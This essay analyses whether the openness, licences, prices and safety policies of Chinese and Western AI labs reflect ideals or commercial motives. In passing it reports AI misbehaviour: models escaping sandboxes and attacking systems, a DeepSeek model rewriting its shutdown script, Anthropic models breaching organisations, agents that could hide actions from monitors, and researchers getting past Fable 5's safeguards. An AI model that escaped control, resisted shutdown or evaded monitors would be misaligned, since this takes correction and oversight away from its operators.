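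That is weak evidence against a simple rule that labs close their models when they get ahead, because companies choose which results to advertise and none of these models leads overall. Alibaba's position also differs from Moonshot's, because its Qwen models are already famous and it owns a cloud business. Keeping the weights secret means every Qwen4-Max customer must rent computing from Alibaba. The second half of the sceptic's theory, that labs close once they have enough users, fits Alibaba quite well.

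The delay before publication probably has a commercial purpose too. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, it promised open weights but at first offered the model only through its own app and paid service. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* notes that this turned interest into customers, and that Alibaba could disrupt the plan by offering a rival open model. Moonshot was the only seller of K3.1 Pro for 12 days. Kimi K3 had been its newest model for 98 days, so if K3.1 Pro lasts as long, Moonshot will have sold it exclusively for about an eighth of that time. Such a short delay leaves the vision of wide diffusion largely intact and still gives Moonshot time to win customers while the model is in the news.

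A lab can also publish less than it sells. Alibaba's hosted version of Qwen3.8-Max is based on the open weights but has extra features for business use. And a published model may be hard to run. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro total about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. Even the compressed version needs two of the eight-chip servers that could hold a trillion-parameter model.

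### Licences

DeepSeek has released all its models since R1 under the MIT licence, according to ChinaTalk. This licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software for free, so a rival can host DeepSeek's models and keep all the revenue.

Moonshot lets people use, modify and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro on two conditions, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 had only the naming condition, so the terms have become stricter.

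The hosting condition protects a lab that pays to train a model from losing the income to a cheaper host. It exempts small users and charges the few companies that could take a lot of business from Moonshot. A profit-seeking lab that wanted the publicity of open weights would choose something like it. DeepSeek could easily add such a clause, so its decision not to is some evidence that it wants its models to spread.

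However, Zhipu also used the MIT licence for its GLM-4.5 models in 2025, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Because a company courting investors made the same choice, DeepSeek's use of the licence is weaker evidence of its ideals. DeepSeek also says it can run its models more cheaply than anyone else, so it may not expect to lose much business to other companies that host them.

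DeepSeek also gives competitors working code. It recently published DeepInfer, software for running models on Huawei's chips, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips*. MiniMax described in a technical report how its M4 model saves memory on such chips. A lab that is behind gains from publishing its methods because other engineers improve them, and both labs want Huawei's chips to work well. Alibaba has a more direct interest. Its chip division, T-Head, makes one of the two Chinese systems MiniMax designed M4 for, so it can profit from a competitor's model.

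### Prices

Park, a writer for the news site Forkast, says Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 percent less than the leading American ones. Prices for the labs' newest models in late 2026 vary more widely. Anthropic charges $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Difference from Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 | $0.59 off-peak, $1.19 at peak hours | 98% or 95% less |
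| MiniMax M4 | $3.10 | 88% less |
| Zhipu GLM-5.4 | about $4.20 | 83% less |
| Alibaba Qwen4-Max | $4.50 | 82% less |
| Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro | $10.00 | 60% less |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | about $10.00 | 60% less |

The figures for GLM-5.4 and GPT-6.2 Sol are derived from a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst's percentages, reported in Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). On this measure, Moonshot's open model costs as much as one of OpenAI's closed ones. Token price is also only part of the cost of a job, because some models use many more tokens than others. Alibaba says the average cost of a task in its internal tests fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max, a much bigger drop than the change in token prices would explain.

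Alibaba's pricing is a problem for the sceptic. *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源* (祝, 2026) gives the international output price of the open Qwen3.8-Max as $6, which is 24 percent of Opus 5's. The closed Qwen4-Max costs $4.50, so Alibaba cut its price by a quarter when it closed its model. The most likely reason is competition, since customers could switch to several similar Chinese models. If so, the low prices of open models also come largely from competition, as Liang predicted when he told investors that no model maker would earn windfall profits.

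Prices are better evidence of a lab's goals when it has more customers than its chips can serve, and two labs have been in that position. Two days after launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers to look after existing ones, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3*. It made people wait instead of raising the price, and it charged a third less for K3.1 Pro than for K3. A lab that wanted AI to reach everyone might do that, but so might one that planned to go public within months and did not want to anger its customers. Moonshot had reached annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June, and Bloomberg reported that it could list in as little as six months.

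DeepSeek charges double at busy hours, as a business with too few chips would do to ration them. Its peak price is only about 5 percent of Anthropic's, and even the peak price did not reduce demand enough. In October its servers went down for about five hours, and some experts blamed a shortage of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. The same report says that when DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash in September, its steep discount pushed down the shares of MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba. DeepSeek's low prices therefore make it harder for its listed rivals to raise money to develop their own open models.

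### Who uses the models

Claims that American companies have adopted Chinese AI mostly rely on traffic at the model marketplace OpenRouter. Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese models handled a record 58 percent of the tokens American firms used there in mid-July, and that American models' share of all traffic on the platform had fallen from about 70 to 30 percent in a year. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites Bloomberg's figure of about 60 percent and GuruFocus's estimate of 63 percent for the first week of July.

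CNBC's figures for American companies are lower. They begin at 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025, stay at 30 percent or more in every week from February 2026, and peak at 46 percent, according to Park. CNBC published them on 7 July, so part of the difference may come from growth after its data ended. CNBC may also have counted a different group of customers. All these numbers come from one platform's traffic, so they are not independent evidence.

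People sometimes start the series at 1.2 percent in late 2024. That figure, from a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenRouter, is the lowest weekly share of Chinese open models in all the platform's traffic. It isn't comparable with the 58 percent figure, which covers only American firms. The rise since early 2025 is still very steep.

OpenRouter also handles only a small part of the market. In late 2025 it processed just over 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's own service for developers averaged about 8.6 trillion, according to the a16z study. Besides purchases made directly from the labs, OpenRouter's data leave out ChatGPT subscriptions, which makes American labs look weaker, and open models that companies run on their own computers, which makes Chinese labs look weaker.

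Token share is also a poor measure of spending. If Chinese models had 58 percent of the tokens and cost 60 percent less per token than the others, they would account for about 36 percent of spending. If they cost 90 percent less, they would account for 12 percent. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's own income per token fell by about 60 percent as Chinese models grew to more than half of its usage.

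Anthropic's statement that businesses use Chinese open models less than closed frontier ones is therefore compatible with the OpenRouter figures. Developers seem to send a lot of routine work to the cheapest model that is good enough, and most companies still buy their main AI service from an American lab. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but so does a platform that earns money when customers switch between models.

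China does best on downloads. In *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*, Liu (2026) cites a figure from China's state broadcaster CCTV that puts Chinese models at 41 percent of global open-model downloads, ahead of the United States. But a downloaded model may be used for years or never, and automated software often downloads the same model many times.

ByteDance's chatbot shows that a closed model can also spread widely, since most of its users could never run a large open model. A lab that wanted the widest possible diffusion would need to offer both an open model that other companies can control and a closed app that ordinary people can use.

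### What DeepSeek gives up

DeepSeek has done little to win those ordinary users. In the talk that leaked in July 2026, Liang told investors that the company had considered shutting down its consumer products last year because it put so little work into them. It kept them because their users were so loyal.

DeepSeek also earns nothing when companies or government offices install its models on their own machines, as many in China did after R1 appeared in 2025. ChinaTalk infers that the business customers who provide most of DeepSeek's revenue must be paying for tokens on its servers. DeepSeek could have sold installation and support as well, without changing its licence. Zhipu earned about 85 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2025 from models it installed on customers' own premises, according to its listing prospectus.

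These choices cost DeepSeek money, so they are better evidence than its low prices, but they support two different visions. Letting other companies install its models for free helps AI spread, while neglecting the app does not, because many people only use AI through an app. Both choices leave DeepSeek's staff free for research, which Liang calls the main quest. He told investors that the company had deliberately left many products unimproved. Employees spend about half their time on projects they choose themselves. DeepSeek is working on continual learning, which nobody has solved, so it is not only trying to copy the leaders. Its spending looks more like a long bid for leadership.

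DeepSeek can afford this partly because its service makes money. In February 2025 it calculated that R1 could bring in $562,027 on an average day, at a profit of 545 percent over cost. That implies costs of about $87,000. The revenue was theoretical because it counted free and discounted use at R1's full price. By 2026 Liang was speaking of hundreds of millions of dollars a year from businesses. He told investors that DeepSeek could soon make a profit and then list its shares.

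The outside money weakens the view that a rich founder is paying for everyone's AI. Investors who put in 30 billion yuan will want a return, and one of them is a state fund. Liang's wealth also consists partly of DeepSeek's paper value. A listed company would find it harder to justify giving away its best product or leaving its app alone.

After the leak, Liang reportedly paused another funding round and postponed the listing again. He seems to have put control of the company ahead of money, at least for a while. That control would keep DeepSeek open only as long as he wants it to be. If DeepSeek publishes a prospectus, investors will be able to see whether it commits the company to open weights or lists them as a risk.

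### What Zhipu and MiniMax offered their investors

Zhipu and MiniMax both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu's prospectus describes the company as China's largest independent developer of large models by revenue, with a 6.6 percent market share in 2024. MiniMax's prospectus reports more than 200 million users in over 200 countries and about 70 percent of revenue from outside mainland China, largely from consumer products such as the companion app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo.

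The companies offered investors sales, customers and international growth. These overlap with diffusion, since a company with users in 200 countries has spread its technology, but they reward paid use rather than free copies. Even an idealistic founder has to explain in a prospectus how shareholders will make money, so only an unusual promise would be evidence of a vision. Neither company promised to keep its best models open even if that reduced its sales.

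The accounts also show that in 2024 Zhipu spent about seven times its revenue on research and development, and MiniMax about six times. Sales could not cover this, so investors were paying for the companies to catch up and hoping for profits later. MiniMax says that reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and evaluation take 30 to 40 percent of its research computing. 72news.ru's *Китайская MiniMax выпустила ИИ-модель M4 на 2,74 трлн параметров* (2026) reports that the company plans to raise the share for reinforcement learning to 50 percent.

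MiniMax's shares had fallen by more than 90 percent before it released M4, according to 72news.ru, a Russian regional site that may not be reliable on this. They then rose by as much as 48 percent on 4 December. If both figures are right, the shares were still worth only about 15 percent of their earlier value. MiniMax calls M4 the frontier of Chinese and open-source models but admits that it is well behind the best foreign ones. The independent testing company Vals AI ranked M4 15th of 45 models, according to ABC Color's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA* (2026). A company in that position needs attention, so its promise to publish M4's weights is what one would expect on commercial grounds.

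Zhipu's shares jumped in June when it opened GLM-5.2, so its investors have rewarded openness. Baidu long kept its models closed but now publishes the weights of some flagships, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Because Baidu changed its policy after rivals had succeeded with openness, market incentives are a better explanation than a change of ideals.

### Safety and weights that nobody can recall

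A lab that expects everyone to have its best model should study what people could do with it before publishing it. Anthropic's paper reports that, as of 2025, none of 13 leading Chinese labs had disclosed tests of whether its models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also cites an April 2026 independent assessment that found Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests related to such weapons much less often than American frontier models did.

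In the autumn, Moonshot reported that it had removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training. The released model solved 81 percent of the problems in Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for an unrestricted version. Moonshot therefore gave up some of the model's capability so that the weights would be safer to publish. Removing the data works better than teaching a model to refuse, because someone who downloads the model has to supply the missing knowledge rather than just undo the refusals.

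But Moonshot's restraint had little effect on what attackers could obtain, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017, which was already open, solved 85.7 percent in the same test. When several labs publish weights, how much danger open models pose depends on the least careful lab.

MiniMax disclosed that M4, while in development, broke several recent encryption schemes, found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, escaped its closed environment and attacked MiniMax's own systems. The company weakened these skills in the public model and will offer a stronger Cyber edition only to approved security researchers. It also said it would publish the weights only after internal and outside reviews. The reviewers would need to check how easily someone could train the hacking skills back into the model, because MiniMax could not prevent this after release.

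Safety is a weak explanation for why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. Alibaba removed data that would improve the model's ability to attack computers and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In October, the Canadian AI company Cohere had reported that an open Qwen model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. But Moonshot also removed hacking data and then published its model.

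In 2024 Zhipu signed the Seoul safety pledge, which committed companies to publish a safety framework. Zhipu was not among the 12 companies that METR listed as having done so at the end of 2025. Britain's AISI published its measurements of GLM-5.2's hacking skills in July 2026, too late for Zhipu to hold back the weights.

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 is the most detailed any of these labs has published. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek will put each model into one of three tiers, separately for each danger:

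1. If the model is weaker than the strongest open model already available, DeepSeek can publish it.
2. If it matches or exceeds that model, DeepSeek must analyse and reduce the risks and approve the release.
3. If it reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek cannot publish the weights without documented evidence that the model is safely below the company's red lines.

Under DeepSeek's policy, approval to offer a model on its own servers does not include approval to publish it, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026). DeepSeek will also test models without the filters it uses on its own service, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without them. About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that one of DeepSeek's models tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of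 tests without the filters and 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

The first tier makes sense because a model that adds nothing to what attackers can already download does little extra harm. But the standard loosens whenever another lab publishes something more dangerous. If Moonshot had released its unrestricted version of K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek could have published a more capable hacking model without extra checks. If each lab reasoned this way and sometimes approved a small step beyond its rivals, open models could become very dangerous without any lab taking a large step.

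The policy also changes Liang's promise to investors that DeepSeek would publish even its strongest model. He made that promise at a meeting where nobody raised the dangers of AGI. DeepSeek now has written rules under which it might withhold such a model. It deserves credit for this, because the unconditional promise was reckless.

The strictest tier applies when DeepSeek reaches the global frontier, which is also when closing a model becomes profitable, so DeepSeek could be closing it for safety or for revenue. Outsiders could tell which from what it does then. A lab that closed a model for safety would first try to remove the dangerous capabilities, publish evidence of the remaining risk and keep releasing its harmless models openly, none of which a lab seeking revenue would have reason to do.

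The decision may not be DeepSeek's alone. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that in October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring companies to get government approval before sharing frontier models abroad. The draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology, and Brand and Lambert think people overreacted to it. But Beijing could later end automatic approval, and Chinese labs would then have to keep their best models at home whether or not they believed in open AI.

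## What the Western labs' conduct supports

In June 2026 Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of its two strongest models, so an American lead did not guarantee access even for people in other democracies. Beijing has so far only proposed deciding which frontier models Chinese labs may share abroad. The Western labs chose most of what they did in 2025 and 2026, though, and the same five tests apply to those choices.

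In the table, "Careful leader" marks conduct that fits a safety-minded company at the frontier. "Democratic lead" marks conduct that treats people differently according to their country. "Pacing" marks a deliberate slowdown. "Commerce" means the same as in the table of Chinese labs.

| Lab | Who may use the best model | Delay before release | Rivals' access | Money and compute | What it gives up |
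|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Careful leader | Careful leader, weakly | Democratic lead, weakly | Bid for leadership | Careful leader |
| OpenAI | Careful leader, weakly | Careful leader, weakly | Commerce | Bid for leadership | Pacing, weakly |
| Google DeepMind | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce |
| Meta | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce | Catch-up | Commerce |
| xAI | Commerce | Commerce | Commerce | Catch-up | Commerce |

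### Whom Anthropic turns away

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are based. It had never offered Claude in China, so the rule mostly affected subsidiaries abroad. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of $200 million would have been about 4 percent of its annualized sales, which were then roughly $5 billion. A lawyer told the news agency AFP that no large American AI company had publicly announced such a ban before. Since Anthropic's competitors had not done the same, the ban is some evidence that it wants democracies to lead in AI.

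The ban also protects Anthropic's business. A company can easily distil Claude through a foreign subsidiary with an ordinary account, and losing 4 percent of sales is worthwhile if the ban sets a low-priced competitor back by several months.

Tighter export controls, which Anthropic argues for, would likewise serve both a democratic lead and the company's commercial interests. Its *2028* paper cites a study's estimate that stronger rules would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. They would also weaken the companies that undercut Anthropic's prices. OpenAI would gain just as much, but Altman told reporters in August 2025 that he doubted chip controls alone would work. Amodei also annoyed Nvidia in January 2026, two months after it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, by comparing selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North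 Korea.

In February 2026 Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a US group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, which supports candidates who want lighter rules. In June Amodei called for independent testing of every model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would look for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could then block or reverse a release.

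Nobody can reverse the release of open weights, so this law would be hardest on labs that publish their models' weights, which Anthropic has never done. Anthropic may sincerely believe in the law, but the proposal is weak evidence of that because it would also handicap Anthropic's competitors.

### Mythos for a short list

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026) reports about 40 recipients, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but none from the European Union. The partners were to repair widely used software before attackers had a similar tool. According to Anthropic, Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month with Mythos than in the whole of 2025.

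The public got a model of this class about two months later. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch. It set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, knowing that this would frustrate users. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards, and admitted that this hurt it with customers.

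Anthropic chose its partners for Mythos largely by how much software they could protect, and it turned away banks and governments that badly wanted the model, as one would expect of a careful leader. A company with commercial motives might also have held Mythos back, because a model that few people can use is hard to distil, needs fewer chips and gets a lot of press for being too dangerous to sell. But a company short of chips would normally serve whoever paid most. The list of partners also favoured American organisations, which fits the aim of a national lead, though many of the companies whose software the whole world uses are American.

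### Pledges and refusals

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause if it could not make a more capable model safe enough. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now relies more on published safety plans and reports about the risks of its models.

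With this policy change, Anthropic put its own position ahead of slowing frontier development. It can defend the change on its own terms, since a careful lab that stops alone leaves the frontier to others. But another American lab is usually only a few months behind, so Anthropic will seldom have a significant lead. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts that labs cut the most corners when competitors are close, which is when the new policy requires the least of Anthropic.

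A few months later Anthropic did pause some of its work. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Anthropic lost research time, but any company whose software had just broken into other organisations' systems would have feared lawsuits and stopped for a while.

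Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is harder to explain by profit. News Ghana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not let it power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for contractors with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, arguing that a wider ban on government use of Claude could cost it billions in revenue, and a judge blocked that ban. OpenAI had meanwhile signed an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits.

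Anthropic gained from the publicity, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, but few profit-seeking companies would risk billions for that. Anthropic's refusal to sign also shows that its two reasons for leading can conflict. The Pentagon regarded the limits as a threat to national security, and in its view a company that wanted America ahead would have signed. Anthropic followed Amodei's rule that democracies should not use AI in ways that make them resemble autocracies.

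Anthropic's offer in September to give outside evaluators the access its employees have carries a different kind of risk for the company, because evaluators may publish embarrassing findings. That makes it stronger evidence than a promise to publish reports the company writes itself. But 11 days earlier, Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without letting Britain's AISI test it first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had not tested an Anthropic model before release, although similar American organisations had access. Anthropic gave no reason. Only a week or so before the launch, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release.

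### The order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not immediately check nationality reliably, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

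The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Only days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order suggesting that the government would not require licences for models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026). Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had also urged Washington to promote American AI around the world.

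The order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, the order kept a British company from using an American model because of a skill the company could get from a Chinese one.

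Anthropic complied but objected publicly. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts, and that this order did not meet that standard. Shortly before the order, Amodei had asked for the government to have such a power, with protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. The objection was therefore consistent with Anthropic's earlier position, but a company that had just lost its best product could be expected to object anyway.

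The British government spent the weekend asking for an exemption. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026), which relies on The Telegraph, quotes a source close to Trump as saying there was "zero chance" of one. Al Carns, who had resigned as armed forces minister that week, said that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been trying out the model and could no longer do so. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported similar alarm among French and Dutch politicians.

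On 26 June Washington let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure (Nordqvist, 2026, *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Axios, 2026, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*), and Fable 5 returned for users everywhere the next day. Mythos 5 took much longer to reach other democracies.

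| Who wanted Mythos 5 | When they could use it |
|---|---|
| More than 100 American companies and institutions | From late June |
| First organisations outside the United States | By mid-July |
| Britain's largest banks | No date as of mid-July |
| The EU's cybersecurity agency | September |

According to Cyprus Mail's *UK banks face cybersecurity risks amid restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the few banks in Britain that had access in July were mainly the British operations of American lenders, so British and American banks there could have different tools to protect themselves. The European Commission had been negotiating with Anthropic since late May, and ECO reports that they spent months disputing what kind of access the agency would get. Some of the delay was therefore due to Anthropic or the Commission, not Washington.

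### What the lead gave other democracies

People outside the United States benefited somewhat from the American lead in those 18 days. Their software was safer because Apple, Microsoft and Firefox ship the same products worldwide, so fixes reach users abroad within days. They could also still use Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had considered its best public model until that week. A Chinese lead might have been worse for them. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built Mythos first, Beijing's hackers could have used it before anyone else.

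But they had no say in who could use the leading models. The order distinguished only between Americans and foreigners, so it applied equally to a hospital in Manchester and a Chinese military laboratory. This national lead differed from the coalition Amodei described, whose members would share chips and defend one another. Anthropic had to obey its own government, so it could not offer its foreign customers the coalition's benefits. The order also worked against America's lead by locking foreign researchers at Anthropic out of the models they had helped to build.

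The order may have helped the Chinese labs as well. Zhipu put GLM-5.2 on sale the day after the order and soon published its weights. The model was weaker than Fable 5, but no government could take it back from a company that had downloaded it. Anthropic says democracies must stay ahead in global distribution, among other areas. But in July Harriet Rees, an adviser appointed by Britain's finance ministry, recommended building relationships with AI companies outside the United States, such as those in China and France.

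European researchers disagreed about what to do. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin argues that Europe must develop its own capable models because America can turn off its models at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot compete with Mythos and should secure access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible trade threats. A contract would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey the order regardless of its contracts. Trade threats might have helped, but they are a poor basis for an alliance. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen adds that Europe would need several providers of its own, because companies may stop publishing weights.

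Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The episode therefore seems to be more than a quarrel between Trump's government and a company it disliked, though the Pentagon dispute makes that explanation plausible. An American government could restrict any lab's models in the same way.

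To get its models back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised designated American government partners earlier access to powerful models, and staff and computing power for joint research. Mint's *Why America's AI policy mustn’t be opaque* objects that the terms of the settlement remain largely unknown. Two months later Anthropic left AISI out of the tests of Mythos 5.1. Nobody has shown that the settlement and the exclusion are connected, but British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist turn among American labs. Since June, Anthropic's conduct has favoured a national lead more than its essays do.

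### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

OpenAI's charter promises that the company will stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI and help it instead. This is the most demanding promise any of the labs has made, and OpenAI has never announced that a rival qualifies. The promise came closest to being tested in November 2023, when Reuters reported that the directors who had just dismissed Altman had approached Anthropic about a merger and asked Amodei to become chief executive. He declined. The reports did not say that the board was acting on the charter. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had considered the merger left.

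OpenAI now seems very unlikely to keep its promise to stand aside. It has taken investors' money on the understanding that it will compete, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. The promise would also apply just when keeping it would cost shareholders most.

Free access to ChatGPT is OpenAI's largest contribution to diffusion. The service has far more users than any Chinese chatbot, and most pay nothing. In early 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements to free users in the United States. Google has funded free search with advertisements for over 20 years, so offering a free product to a huge audience is weak evidence of a company's ideals. Free users also rarely get the best version. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, it promised the model first to selected organisations, then to paying subscribers and businesses.

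OpenAI's open models trail its closed ones. It published gpt-oss in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and sell it. By OpenAI's own tests, the larger version was about as good as o4-mini, a small closed model released four months earlier, and two days later OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-5. That January, after DeepSeek's R1 drew the world's attention, Altman had said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on openness. But a company losing developers to free Chinese models would have released an open model whatever it thought about openness.

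OpenAI took one precaution that the Chinese labs seldom reported at the time. Before publishing gpt-oss, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to find out what someone with the weights could do. It concluded that this version stayed below the level its safety policy calls High.

OpenAI has also followed Anthropic in restricting its best hacking tools. Astra was the first model it placed at the Critical level for cyber risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities, and the version on general sale refuses advanced requests. Either both companies are careful or both fear being blamed for a disaster. The effect on the public is the same, but fear of blame would weaken as a motive if competitors began selling such tools without restrictions.

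### Two pauses and a model OpenAI shelved

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it had slowed its development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face by agents OpenAI was testing and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to the analyst firm Constellation Research, it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

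Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that labs and countries should start building tools to coordinate such pauses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes an OpenAI monitoring system that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If staff cannot rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the work. The system adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

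The slowdown was short. OpenAI started its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing Astra six days later. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again, this time halting the training and internal use of its most capable models.

OpenAI ended that second pause on 1 October, after 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports, but it announced this only on 23 October. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training.

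The agents' tests show that the pause had a purpose, though OpenAI designed and judged them itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

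The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all progress, they would have used up only about a seventh of a six-month lead over the Chinese labs, so they are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a pause long enough to lose first place. Both also followed accidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and with that many potential complainants it has good commercial reasons to stop and fix its systems.

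Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said in September that OpenAI had dropped plans for an October release because the model did not reliably stay within the limits users set for it. OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion, so it was a bad time to withhold a flagship model. But businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a careful seller of ordinary software might have delayed it too. By December OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model. Its conduct favours its own lead most of the time, and a slower frontier for a few weeks after something goes wrong.

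### Meta closes its best model

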